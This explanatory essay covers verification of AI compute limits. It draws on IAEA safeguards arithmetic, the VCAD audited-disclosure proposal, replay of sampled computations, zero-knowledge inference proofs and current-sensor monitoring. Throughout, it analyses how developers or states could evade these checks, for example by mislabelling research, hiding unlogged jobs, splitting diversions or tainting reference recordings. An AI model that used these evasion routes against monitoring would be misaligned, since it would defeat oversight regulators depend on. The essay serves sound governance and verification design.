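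The 8 kg figure is defended mostly as a tool for planning inspections. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to calling it either the minimum or the approximate amount for a bomb, and treats it as a figure that determines what inspections the IAEA carries out and how often. Halving it to 4 kg, the value the US Department of Energy uses under different assumptions about the adversary, would require inspections about twice as often. Moore describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded, which makes any change a political fight among its members.

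A lower figure also requires larger samples. In a hypothetical store of 1,000 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, an inspector who wants a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg has to examine 251 containers. Detecting the loss of 4 kg takes 438, and 1 kg takes 900.

In some plants, more inspection wouldn't be enough. Cochran and Paine give a simplified example of a fuel factory where 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the equipment each year, and the operator can measure it only to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, just under the present significant quantity. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the factory to shut down for a clean-out. Cochran and Paine suspect this is one reason the IAEA keeps the higher figure.

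The critics have the stronger argument on the physics. The IAEA's own criterion is whether it is possible to make a bomb, and the 1951 tests show that it is possible with well under 8 kg. The cost argument is serious, but it concerns how much inspection states will pay for. Moore in effect concedes as much, writing that if a state can divert enough for a weapon without detection, the system arguably has a "hole" that needs continual review.

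The designers of a compute regime could avoid this confusion by publishing two figures: the amount of undeclared research compute they think matters, and the amount their inspectors can reliably detect. If the second is larger, people can debate whether to pay to close the gap. The designers would also have to schedule revisions, because better algorithms let researchers do more each year with the same chip-hours. Even the plutonium figure became contentious, though the properties of plutonium don't change.

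### From single plants to whole states

Goals for single plants are also weak because a cheat can split the violation among several plants. Suppose the goal is 36 million hours, as before, and the auditor has achieved the required sigma of 12.3 million. If a state hides all 36 million at one developer, the chance of detection is 90%. If it hides 18 million at each of two developers, each account has a 43% chance of triggering an alarm, and the chance of at least one alarm is 67%. With 9 million at each of four developers, that chance falls to 55%. Adding the two developers' accounts together before testing doesn't help, because their errors also combine, and the chance of detection is then 66%. To do better, the auditor needs evidence from outside the accounts.

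The IAEA's experience supports the same conclusion. Between 1988 and 1995 it developed its Safeguards Criteria, which specify for each type of plant what inspectors must check, how often and how thoroughly. The Criteria take no account of differences between states and assume that any state might have hidden facilities to turn diverted material into a weapon. This is the purest version of the fixed-goal approach, and its obvious appeal is that it treats every government the same. But in the 1990s some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements turned out to have material and activities at places they had never declared. Checking known plants more thoroughly would not have found them.

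The IAEA responded by verifying that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement with each state, which lets inspectors see more. If a state has this agreement in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. The IAEA calls this the broader conclusion and first drew it in 1999. After drawing it for a state, the IAEA can do less inspection at some of the state's plants and may allow itself longer to detect a diversion.

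Since then the agency has moved to a customised plan for each state. Analysts list the technically plausible routes for the state to acquire one significant quantity in metal form. One route might begin with declared spent fuel, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant and end with conversion to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors then concentrate on the steps that matter most. A similar analysis for compute might identify a route that starts with mislabelled hours at two companies, continues with the transfer of code and results between them, and ends with a training run in an unlisted building. An auditor unlikely to spot the first step in the accounts might still catch the second or third.

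The IAEA still uses these numbers, but the amount of inspection now varies by state, which critics of fixed goals can fairly cite as a retreat from uniform rules. The significant quantity defines where a route ends, and inspectors can still have a target such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set time. To limit favouritism, the IAEA restricts itself to six factual considerations, including the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting and its record of cooperation. The analysis of routes may not involve judging the state's intentions. NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) describes the process for reaching broader conclusions as deservedly accepted, although those involved still see room for improvement.

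State-specific plans do lose some of the original advantage, though. The Criteria set the same requirements for every plant of a given type. A state's plan is an internal IAEA document, and although the agency consults the government concerned, other governments can't use it to check whether inspectors met their targets. This would be a serious loss between AI rivals, because each side would want to know how closely inspectors were watching the other. A compute agreement could keep the quantity, deadline and detection probability public and uniform, and let inspectors vary only the methods they use to meet these goals.

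### What has carried over to AI

People applying IAEA methods to AI have mostly adopted the agency's later practice of combining many kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared uses, which resembles the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness. They propose six layers of verification to cover both kinds of use, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone if fully built.

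| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers, and chips that may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | Declared jobs that don't add up to the total compute used | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
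| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The sensor layer most closely resembles a nuclear material balance, because it compares the declared jobs with an independent estimate of the total. Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

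A fixed detection goal would let designers work out how good each layer has to be. If the six layers were fully independent, each would need only a 32% chance of catching a violation for the overall chance to reach 90%. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so six layers with a 5% rate each would give an honest operator a 26% chance of at least one. The 32% figure is probably too low because the layers are not fully independent. A government that can frighten employees into silence, for example, weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. There is also little evidence yet on how well each layer would work. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to be open to circumvention until research has advanced substantially. The other three could start with relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear.

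The most detailed comparison of tools comes from Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Krawec went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, looked for an AI counterpart to each, and assessed how feasible it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be in place. Three of them illustrate the range:

- **A database of open sources** rates high. The IAEA's own system gathers news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any company or state.
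- **Voluntary reporting** rates medium, because it depends on companies' willingness. Krawec's examples include summaries of compute use, and Anthropic's published allocation figures are an early case.
- **An itemised inventory** rates low. Data centre operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment, but that would take a central body with the power to compel them, and none exists.

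That ranking is a problem for anyone who wants fixed goals soon. The IAEA uses the itemised inventory directly in the material balance, and a compute account likewise can't begin without a count of the chips. A database of news reports can help identify a suspicious building, but it can't support a claim of 90% detection probability. Krawec nevertheless holds that verification truly works only where formal benchmarks exist, and notes that AI has none.

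Neither Krawec nor Baker and colleagues propose a numerical significant quantity for compute. Baker and colleagues use a limit of thousands of chips over several months only to define the scope of their study. The closest figure is Baker's earlier assumption of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, which Baker did not derive from what such a project could achieve. That range also spans a factor of ten, whereas the IAEA sets a single figure of 8 kg for plutonium.

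## The case for an audited margin of error in company disclosures

In a safeguards-style regime, the parties decide what inspectors must be able to detect, then fund accounts accurate enough for them to detect it. Under verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026, a company regularly publishes how it divided its compute among uses, an independent auditor checks the figures, and the published document includes an estimate of how wrong they might be. The tolerance therefore depends on how accurate an audit can be in practice, not on an agreed quantity.

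Lifland, who set out the idea a week earlier, considers the audit essential and publication merely desirable. In principle, the auditor could report only to a regulator, but competitors deciding whether to slow down too would then have to rely on an error estimate they couldn't see.

### From job log to published shares

The company starts by recording every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the period and the person or account responsible. The rest depends on the kind of work. (Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.)

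| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the job under observation |

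In the sample log that accompanies the proposal, one research job takes 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the entry names its owner, training script and dataset. Entries also refer to each other, so if an AI agent started a job that has no entry of its own, the auditor knows that something is missing. However, some customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their text, so the auditor sees their token counts but no transcripts.

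The company then converts all the chip-hours to one unit and uses AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Generating or filtering training data counts as capabilities research. So does customer traffic that the company later trains on, and including it raises the research share in the sample disclosure from 64% to 66%. The company separately estimates idle time, which covers spare machines kept ready, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

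The published disclosure, which might appear every two weeks, gives the shares, the method, the rates for converting chips and an analysis of possible mistakes. It also describes perhaps 30 of the projects that the company didn't classify as capabilities research. The company picks them at random in proportion to their compute, so splitting a large project into many small ones doesn't make it less likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covers a mislabelled project. But the company writes the descriptions, and readers would recognise the project only if its description were honest. The auditor is more likely to recognise it because they can read the project's code and data.

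### Why a cap makes the audit harder

A company that faces no limit on research has little to gain from understating it. Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would create strong pressure to cheat. Their example of a company before and after reallocation shows how strong that pressure would be. Capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safeguard classifiers and other research each rise from 4% to 11%. A developer with a million H100e would have to move 450,000 of them out of capabilities research. The permitted categories would also be much larger, so extra chip-hours in them would be harder to notice.

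Larsen and Dean list seven kinds of attack on the accounts. Two of those that worry them most can happen without an outright lie: using compute outside the company, and classifying capabilities research as something else. A manager trying to stay under 15% might settle every borderline case in the company's favour. Larsen and Dean recommend that each disclosure state that the company does neither of these things. An auditor who later found a violation could point to a false statement, which is harder to explain away than a generous classification.

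Larsen and Dean also worry about executives who lie and about conspiracies hidden from the leadership. Legal liability should help more with the conspiracies. Larsen and Dean expect a chief executive and board who might be liable for a false disclosure to check it carefully themselves, but executives who are cheating would have no such motive.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes other measures. Auditors would have the same access as privileged employees. Companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, since either could bring in research results from outside. If the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify the shares. Larsen and Dean argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant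 pressure to cheat.

### What an error of 6% would allow

Larsen and Dean's one-sentence summary of this estimate gives no denominator, and the possible readings are far apart. Take a company that declares a research share of 15%, exactly at the cap:

- **Six points of total compute.** The true share could be 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the rule allows. For the developer with a million H100e, the excess is 60,000 H100e running all the time.
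- **6% of the hours declared as something other than research.** These hours make up 85% of the total, so the auditor could miss 5.1 points, and the true share could be 20.1%.
- **6% of the research figure.** The true share could be only 15.9%, an excess of 9,000 H100e.

The last reading is hard to reconcile with the attacks that Larsen and Dean describe. A cheating company moves research hours into other categories or off the books, and the amount it can move depends on how well the auditor checks those places, not on the size of the declared research share. Anyone setting a tolerance should therefore assume six points of total compute unless the rule specifies otherwise.

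On that assumption, the same error matters more as the cap gets tighter:

| Declared research share | True share with an error of six points | Excess over the declared amount | True share with an error of 6% of the research figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (no cap) | 70% | 9% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 16% | 60% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 5.3% |

The 5% row is plausible because the August proposal includes an option in which companies devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities.

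A rule would also have to define "limit the error." If six points is the smallest diversion that the audit detects with 90% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, sigma must be about 2% of total compute. If six points is sigma, the smallest diversion detected at those rates is 17.6 points, more than the entire 15% allowance. "Limit" seems closer to the first meaning, or even to a hard maximum.

Honest errors partly cancel, but a cheating company can push every error in the same direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could hide two points of compute in chips missing from the inventory, one in unlogged jobs, two in mislabelled research and one in false idle time, for a total of six. An auditor who treated these as independent errors and took the square root of the sum of their squares would report only 3.2. The company could also hide the same amount in every disclosure, so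 a longer accounting period wouldn't average it away. Over a year, 60,000 H100e is well within the range that Baker assumed for a serious violation.

The regulator could allow for the error by lowering the declared limit from 15% to 9%, so that even a company that exploited all six points of error would stay within 15%. An honest company would then lose 40% of its allowance, but it would have a reason to pay for a better audit, because each point of error removed would give it back a point of research compute. Anthropic's stock market filing shows spending of $8.9 billion in six months, and at that rate one point is worth about $89 million every six months. If the regulator instead kept the limit at 15% and tolerated the error, a company that wanted to do more research would prefer a worse audit.

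The 6% is a forecast of what a proposed audit could achieve, so much of it has to be judgement. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. Some possible errors are measurable, such as how often a chip count is wrong. The amount of disguised research that auditors would miss is much harder to estimate, because undetected cheating leaves no record to count.

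Tests could replace some of this judgement. A company's board could plant disguised research jobs without telling the auditor which ones, and count how many the auditor found. If the auditor missed 3 of 30, the best estimate of the miss rate would be 10%, though with so few jobs it could plausibly be as high as 24%. The miss rate might be higher still for jobs hidden by people with more time and more at stake than those who designed the test.

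### Materiality in financial audits

Financial auditors also accept that accounts contain errors, but they decide how much error is acceptable before they start testing. An error is material if it could influence someone who relies on the accounts, and a common starting point for the materiality threshold is 5% of profit before tax. Auditors then set a lower figure, the tolerable misstatement, for each part of the accounts they test. The lower figure leaves a margin for small errors that are material when added together, and for errors that the tests miss.

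VCAD as proposed reports the error only after the audit is over. It could instead set an acceptable error before testing begins, as financial auditors do. If a regulator would accept an error of at most six percentage points of total compute, the auditor might allow one and a half points each for the inventory, the log and the classification, and keep the rest in reserve. These figures would determine how many jobs to sample. If the error turned out larger than planned, the auditor would have to test more or decline to approve the disclosure. Under the current proposal, a company could publish an error of eight points and still comply with the disclosure rule.

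The percentage is also only a starting point in financial auditing. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned companies and auditors against relying on it alone, because a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it conceals a failure to comply with a regulation. By the same reasoning, a half-point error that moves a company's reported figure from 15.3% to 14.8%, and so under its cap, matters more than a three-point error at a company with no cap. A tolerance for honest error shouldn't protect a company that deliberately misstates its figure up to the limit.

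An ordinary financial audit might not detect misclassified compute. If a company with a compute bill like the one Downing reports for Anthropic moved 6% of it, or $534 million, from research to serving customers, its total costs and profit would stay the same. But it would appear to earn a smaller margin on each sale, which investors would dislike. A company under a compute cap therefore has a reason to understate research, but also a reason to understate the cost of serving customers. This is a good argument for putting compute disclosures in financial reports, as Larsen and Dean suggest, provided someone checks that the hours and the dollars are consistent.

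### Who decides what counts as research

Under VCAD, the company initially decides which jobs are capabilities research. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research. The company knows more about its own work than the regulator does, and most projects will probably mix the two.

The August proposal tried to avoid the distinction by requiring companies to release the code and results of all work done with the compute reserved for safety, with limited exceptions approved by auditors. A company could still use that compute to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, it might also keep its best production code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the research less relevant. The project therefore suggested starting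 with a safety minimum of about 5%, small enough to be acceptable even if all of it advanced capabilities, and raising it later.

Even correctly labelled safety research can help capabilities. In its modelling, the project assumed that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of total compute to them. This would double the effective research share of a company with a 5% allowance. The assumed spillover is nearly as large as the six-point error, and auditing the labels would not reveal it.

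Larsen and Dean's November version relies on classification again. They say the exact definition isn't very important, so long as a company can't use its permitted internal compute to greatly improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write such a definition. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities research, and they disregard activities that need little compute. They also want reasonable experts to apply the definition the same way, even if those experts disagree about how much a particular project helps capabilities.

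They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They add exemptions so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and so that people outside the companies can use the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If auditors found the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development too hard to apply, a regulator could drop either or both.

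In Larsen and Dean's example of a company after reallocation, research other than capabilities research takes 11% of compute. Counting all of it towards the cap would remove the most obvious way to disguise capabilities research by mislabelling it. But safety researchers would then compete with capabilities researchers for the same allowance, and a company under commercial pressure would probably cut safety research first. The exemption for other research is probably worth keeping while the auditor can read the code and data behind the jobs, but it is much harder to defend if the auditor sees only the company's labels.

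### Whether the auditor can rely on the logs

Even an auditor with complete access to the log can't find a job that the company never entered, unless another entry refers to it. The project's main responses to this problem are auditors who work inside the company, whistleblowers, and penalties severe enough to make a false log dangerous. All three depend on people inside the company noticing and reporting what is wrong, so they should work better against a scheme that needs hundreds of engineers than against one that needs five.

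Records held by other companies would also be useful. A cloud provider knows how many chips it rented to a developer, and the developer can't alter the provider's invoices. Public filings don't yet supply this evidence. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call Anthropic's filing the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. But they complain that it doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, and that Anthropic had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. They want the SEC to ask for more information. A compute auditor should have access to these contracts, whether or not the public does.

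Some critics doubt that a limit on compute is the right rule to audit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. Leicht would combine them in sequence with safety standards that a company must meet before continuing development, and with limits on how much progress it may make at a time. The August proposal has a similar backup, in which the government measures what the models can do and adjusts the compute shares accordingly. If a company's models improved much faster than its declared research could explain, the auditor would have a reason to look again. The measurement wouldn't prove cheating, though, because a better algorithm could produce the same jump as hidden compute.

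The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would prefer to restrict companies' internal use of new models. elifland and romeo (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that compute caps are about equally good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be ideal. A restriction on internal use would still require compute accounts because, as Lifland argues, an auditor would have to check that no internal job was running a restricted model.

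*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verification between rival states requires evidence about individual computations, because high-level shares reveal too little about covert development. VCAD gives the auditor an entry for each job, but the company writes that entry, and a rival state would want evidence that it accurately describes what the job did.

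## The case for checking the computations themselves

A rival state could get that evidence by recording what enters and leaves the chips and re-running a random sample of the computations. The aim is to leave almost nothing at a declared site unexplained. When the verifier sees only totals, chip-hours resemble bulk nuclear material, where some discrepancy is normal. Being able to pick out and test a single computation makes them more like countable items.

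Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a system. Cankaya wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, but calls it a working draft and invites experts to point out mistakes.

### Why totals are too coarse between rivals

Cankaya assumes that the operator (the state whose data centre is under inspection, and all its companies) is secretly trying to break the agreement, and that the verifier (the rival state) is trying to steal the operator's models, code and data. Auditors of a company disclosure would read the company's job logs, but neither state would let the other's auditors read its own.

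Rival states might also negotiate rules that have little to do with compute totals. Cankaya's examples include registering every model during and after training, using only approved models (even inside a company), and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. A verifier can learn little about compliance with any of these rules from how a site divides its compute between training and inference (running a trained model to get outputs). For example, a site could report its inference share correctly while running an unapproved model.

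This argument is weaker for a cap on research compute, which is itself a rule about a total. The case for individual checks there rests on measurement error. At a developer with a million H100e, even a monthly balance accurate to 1% reliably detects only diversions of about 29,000 H100e or more, and it misses mislabelled hours. A domestic regulator might accept those limits because it can question staff and prosecute executives, but a rival state can't do either.

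Cankaya accepts imperfect security because a state that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to avoid detection every time. To deter cheating, the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain, a condition Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. If getting caught would lose a state five times what it hoped to gain, any probability above 20% should deter it. If the loss were only a tenth more than the gain, even 90% would not be enough.

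### From recorded traffic to a verdict

Cankaya's system separates collecting evidence from examining it:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips.
2. The taps reduce the traffic to hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the content but would change if anyone altered it. Only the hashes go to the verifier. They commit the operator to the original data, which it keeps.
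3. The operator writes a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as a reply to a customer.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data into a set of isolated computers inside its own data centre.
5. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation, and test whether it obeyed the rules. They release only a brief verdict in a format that both sides have agreed.

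The isolated set contains at least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Nothing leaves the set until their results match, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both sides must still trust some simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters and one-way links, which they can inspect under a microscope.

An auditor who relies on company disclosures can't find a job that the company never logged. The taps address this weakness because the hashes exist whether or not the operator lists the job, and in principle the operator must be able to explain all outgoing traffic. Cankaya also suggests comparing the work that replay confirms with what the chips could have done in the same time. This again calculates unaccounted compute, but with tested computations in place of the operator's own log.

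Stored records have another advantage over totals. If inspection software improves next year, the verifier can use it to examine this year's traffic, so a cheat would have to anticipate what future inspectors might look for.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and be ready in weeks or months. That seems optimistic, because Baker and colleagues expect the strongest taps to need redesigned hardware. Cankaya thinks off-the-shelf components could suffice in principle, but acknowledges that nobody has yet built one important part, a filter in fixed circuitry that removes hidden signals from network traffic. The data centre would also need continuous physical monitoring, and the system covers only sites that the verifier knows about.

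### The arithmetic of replay

Suppose the verifier re-runs a randomly chosen fraction f of all computations, and the operator has committed to its records before learning which ones. If k computations are false, the reasoning that inspectors use for sampling nuclear containers gives

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 0.1%, the verifier has a 9.5% chance of catching at least one of 100 false computations. The chance reaches 50% at about 700 false computations and 90% at about 2,300. These numbers are the same whether the site performs ten million or ten billion computations a month.

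Replay at this rate takes little compute. If re-running a computation takes as much compute as the original run, the verifier needs computing capacity equal to 0.1% of the site's. If the verifier's hardware has to imitate the operator's chips and is ten times less efficient, the verifier needs 1%.

But 2,300 is a number of computations, not of chip-hours. If the operator could enter a whole training run as one computation, a single false entry could conceal the 34 million hours of a run on 100,000 H100e for two weeks, and it would escape 99.9% of the time. The regime therefore needs a maximum size c for each computation. Anyone who wants to hide M chip-hours then needs at least M/c false computations, and

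detection probability ≥ 1 − (1 − f)^(M/c)

The table shows how much an operator could hide before the chance of detection reached 90%, with f at 0.1%.

| Largest permitted computation | Hidden total at 90% detection | Same total as chips running all month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100e-second | 0.64 H100e-hours | Less than 0.001 H100e |
| 1 H100e-hour | 2,300 H100e-hours | 3 H100e |
| 1,000 H100e-hours | 2.3 million H100e-hours | 3,200 H100e |
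| 15,600 H100e-hours | 36 million H100e-hours | 50,000 H100e |

The last row matches the goal in the earlier example of fixed detection targets. A regime with that goal could allow fairly large computations, but if it sets no cap, the hidden total has no limit.

The verifier also has to check that the operator respects the cap. For a sampled computation, the re-run shows how much compute it took. For the others, the verifier can use the number of chips in the group and the times the hashes arrived to calculate the most compute the chips could have performed between hashes. It could instead sample in proportion to compute, which makes large jobs more likely to be chosen. But it would still have to re-run any job it sampled, so the operator would have to divide a long training run into pieces and save the model's state between them.

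Cankaya uses the same statistics to calculate that if 3,000 randomly chosen computations all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the total are false. If the computations are about the same size, that limits the developer with a million H100e to roughly 1,000 H100e of mislabelled work. Larsen and Dean hope to achieve an error of 6% with a company audit, which would allow 60,000 H100e if it means 6% of total compute. Cankaya's calculation assumes that every check of a false computation detects it. The limit would double if checks missed half of the false computations at random, and the checks would set no limit if the developer had a disguise that worked every time.

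### What zero-knowledge proofs cost now

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. Since the verifier's equipment would never handle the operator's data, the isolated computers would be unnecessary. The obstacle has been speed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, but that the gap has been closing for two years.

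In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype based on a type of zero-knowledge proof called a zkSNARK. The provider first commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a given response. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the overhead is 70 to 95 times. (MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text.)

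If that overhead is measured in compute relative to ordinary inference, proving every response would take far too much compute, but proving a small sample would be manageable. Proving one response in a thousand would add between 7% and 9.5% to the compute used for inference, and proving one in ten thousand would add less than 1%.

Cankaya had already calculated that much slower proofs could be useful. With zkLLM, an earlier system, proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the operator sets aside 100 chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, those chips produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of these succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false. Extrapolating a trend from much smaller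 models, Cankaya expects each proof for a model a hundred times larger to take ten times as much chip time, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips.

In this imaginary fleet, the average request takes about one chip-second. At FlashProve's overhead, 11,000 proofs a day would need only about a dozen chips. But 0.028% of 17 billion requests is still nearly five million a day. If these are of ordinary size, they matter little, because together they would use the equivalent of 56 chips. Larger ones would use more, which is another reason to cap the size of each computation.

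A faster approach is to check only parts of each computation. In the method Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the operator commits to a record of a computation's intermediate steps, then opens randomly chosen parts of it. In tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. However, it gives statistical assurance about each computation instead of a full proof.

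None of these proofs shows that the chips did nothing else. Anthropic's main example is a user who wants to know that a routing service hasn't secretly substituted a different model, and a proof about one response is enough for that user. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. For that purpose, a verifier would still need the network records, or something like them, to know that the list of computations was complete.

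### Measuring the current that a chip draws

A sensor outside the chip needs less cooperation from the operator than replay does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one on a GPU, the type of chip that most AI developers use. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a wire and senses the current in it. It recorded the chip's supply current for 23.4 hours, during which the chip was at times idle, training or running inference.

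Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, which was idle time and inference. The model flagged anything sufficiently different as suspicious, so the verifier needed no examples of prohibited work or of attempts to disguise it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows (short stretches of the recording) that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.

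Kimpson also ran the model continuously over successive windows. It detected all 188 episodes in which training shared the chip's time with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Detection succeeded in all 188 attempts, so the true miss rate for episodes like these is probably below 1.6%. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because it is based on a single alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate would mean about 80 false alarms a month for each GPU, which would overwhelm inspectors of a large fleet unless they combined the signals before acting.

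The reference recording is the main weakness. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, so a verifier would almost certainly notice the mistake. But if the operator ran training while the verifier was recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor could later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work, so the absence of alarms would not be evidence of compliance. The verifier would need to confirm independently what the chip did during the reference recording, perhaps by replay.

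Current measurements are coarse, which has some value between rivals. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that coarse sensors reveal less commercial information, and that external measurements are likely harder to manipulate in some ways than reports generated inside an adversary's data centre. Kimpson's detection results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method would withstand a state with years to prepare. The study covered five disguises, a small sample of what such a state might try.

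### Secrets, errors and false accusations

Replay requires the operator to load its most valuable secrets, including model weights and customers' messages, into a room with the verifier's computers. Cankaya accepts that this room would need stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, because even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room could be as small as three server racks, which makes strict protection more practical.

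Limiting the rate of any leak protects large secrets far better than small ones. At one kilobit per second, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, while leaking a one-page description of a new training method would take about half a minute. Zero-knowledge proofs are the better answer to this objection if their computing requirements fall far enough, although standard systems require the operator to disclose the model's architecture.

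Another difficulty is that honest computations don't always give the same result twice. Chips round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can change the total slightly, and sometimes this changes the next word a model produces. If the verifier allows for small differences, it can miss cheating that stays within the allowed range.

Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact model weights, the software versions, how the operator split the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes during inference. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly for a 4-billion-parameter model. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that also handles outputs that can't be reproduced. The problem looks solvable for inference, but an AI company would have to solve it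 for all its models and check again after every software update.

The cost of the rest of the system is harder to judge than the cost of replay. Cankaya's estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the expected customer traffic, but Cankaya lists the actual composition of data-centre traffic as an open question.

The hardest objection is that a mismatch may not prove cheating. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the check outright. But if the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied, or a stray cosmic ray or a software fault may have changed the result. Cankaya warns that a cheat could pass off violations as malfunctions, and that a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical faults before using it, and agreeing in advance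 on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The proposal doesn't specify what those investigations would involve.

So even this approach needs a tolerated discrepancy, expressed as a number of unexplained mismatches instead of chip-hours. Suppose again that the verifier re-runs 0.1% of computations. If it acts on any mismatch, it has a 90% chance of catching an operator with 2,300 false computations in a month. If it forgives one mismatch a month, the same chance requires about 3,900 false computations, and if it forgives five, about 9,300. With a cap of one H100e-hour per computation, 9,300 false computations amount to at most 13 H100e running all month, so a small cap lets the verifier forgive a few mismatches.

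The number of mismatches the verifier forgives has to grow with the number of checks, though. A site with a billion computations a month would have a million replays. If the verifier forgives five mismatches and wants a false-alarm rate below 5% a month, honest faults must occur in fewer than about 2.6 replays per million. Only testing can show whether real systems are that reliable. The verifier could also re-run each mismatch to eliminate faults in the replay itself, then sample more heavily around those that remain, because a hidden project, unlike a random fault, would probably have left other false records nearby.

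*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but it rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the adversary Cankaya assumes. Cankaya proposes a combination that nobody has yet built, so the ratings don't refute the proposal, but they do mean that a government couldn't buy such a system today.

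### Whether to allow only inference

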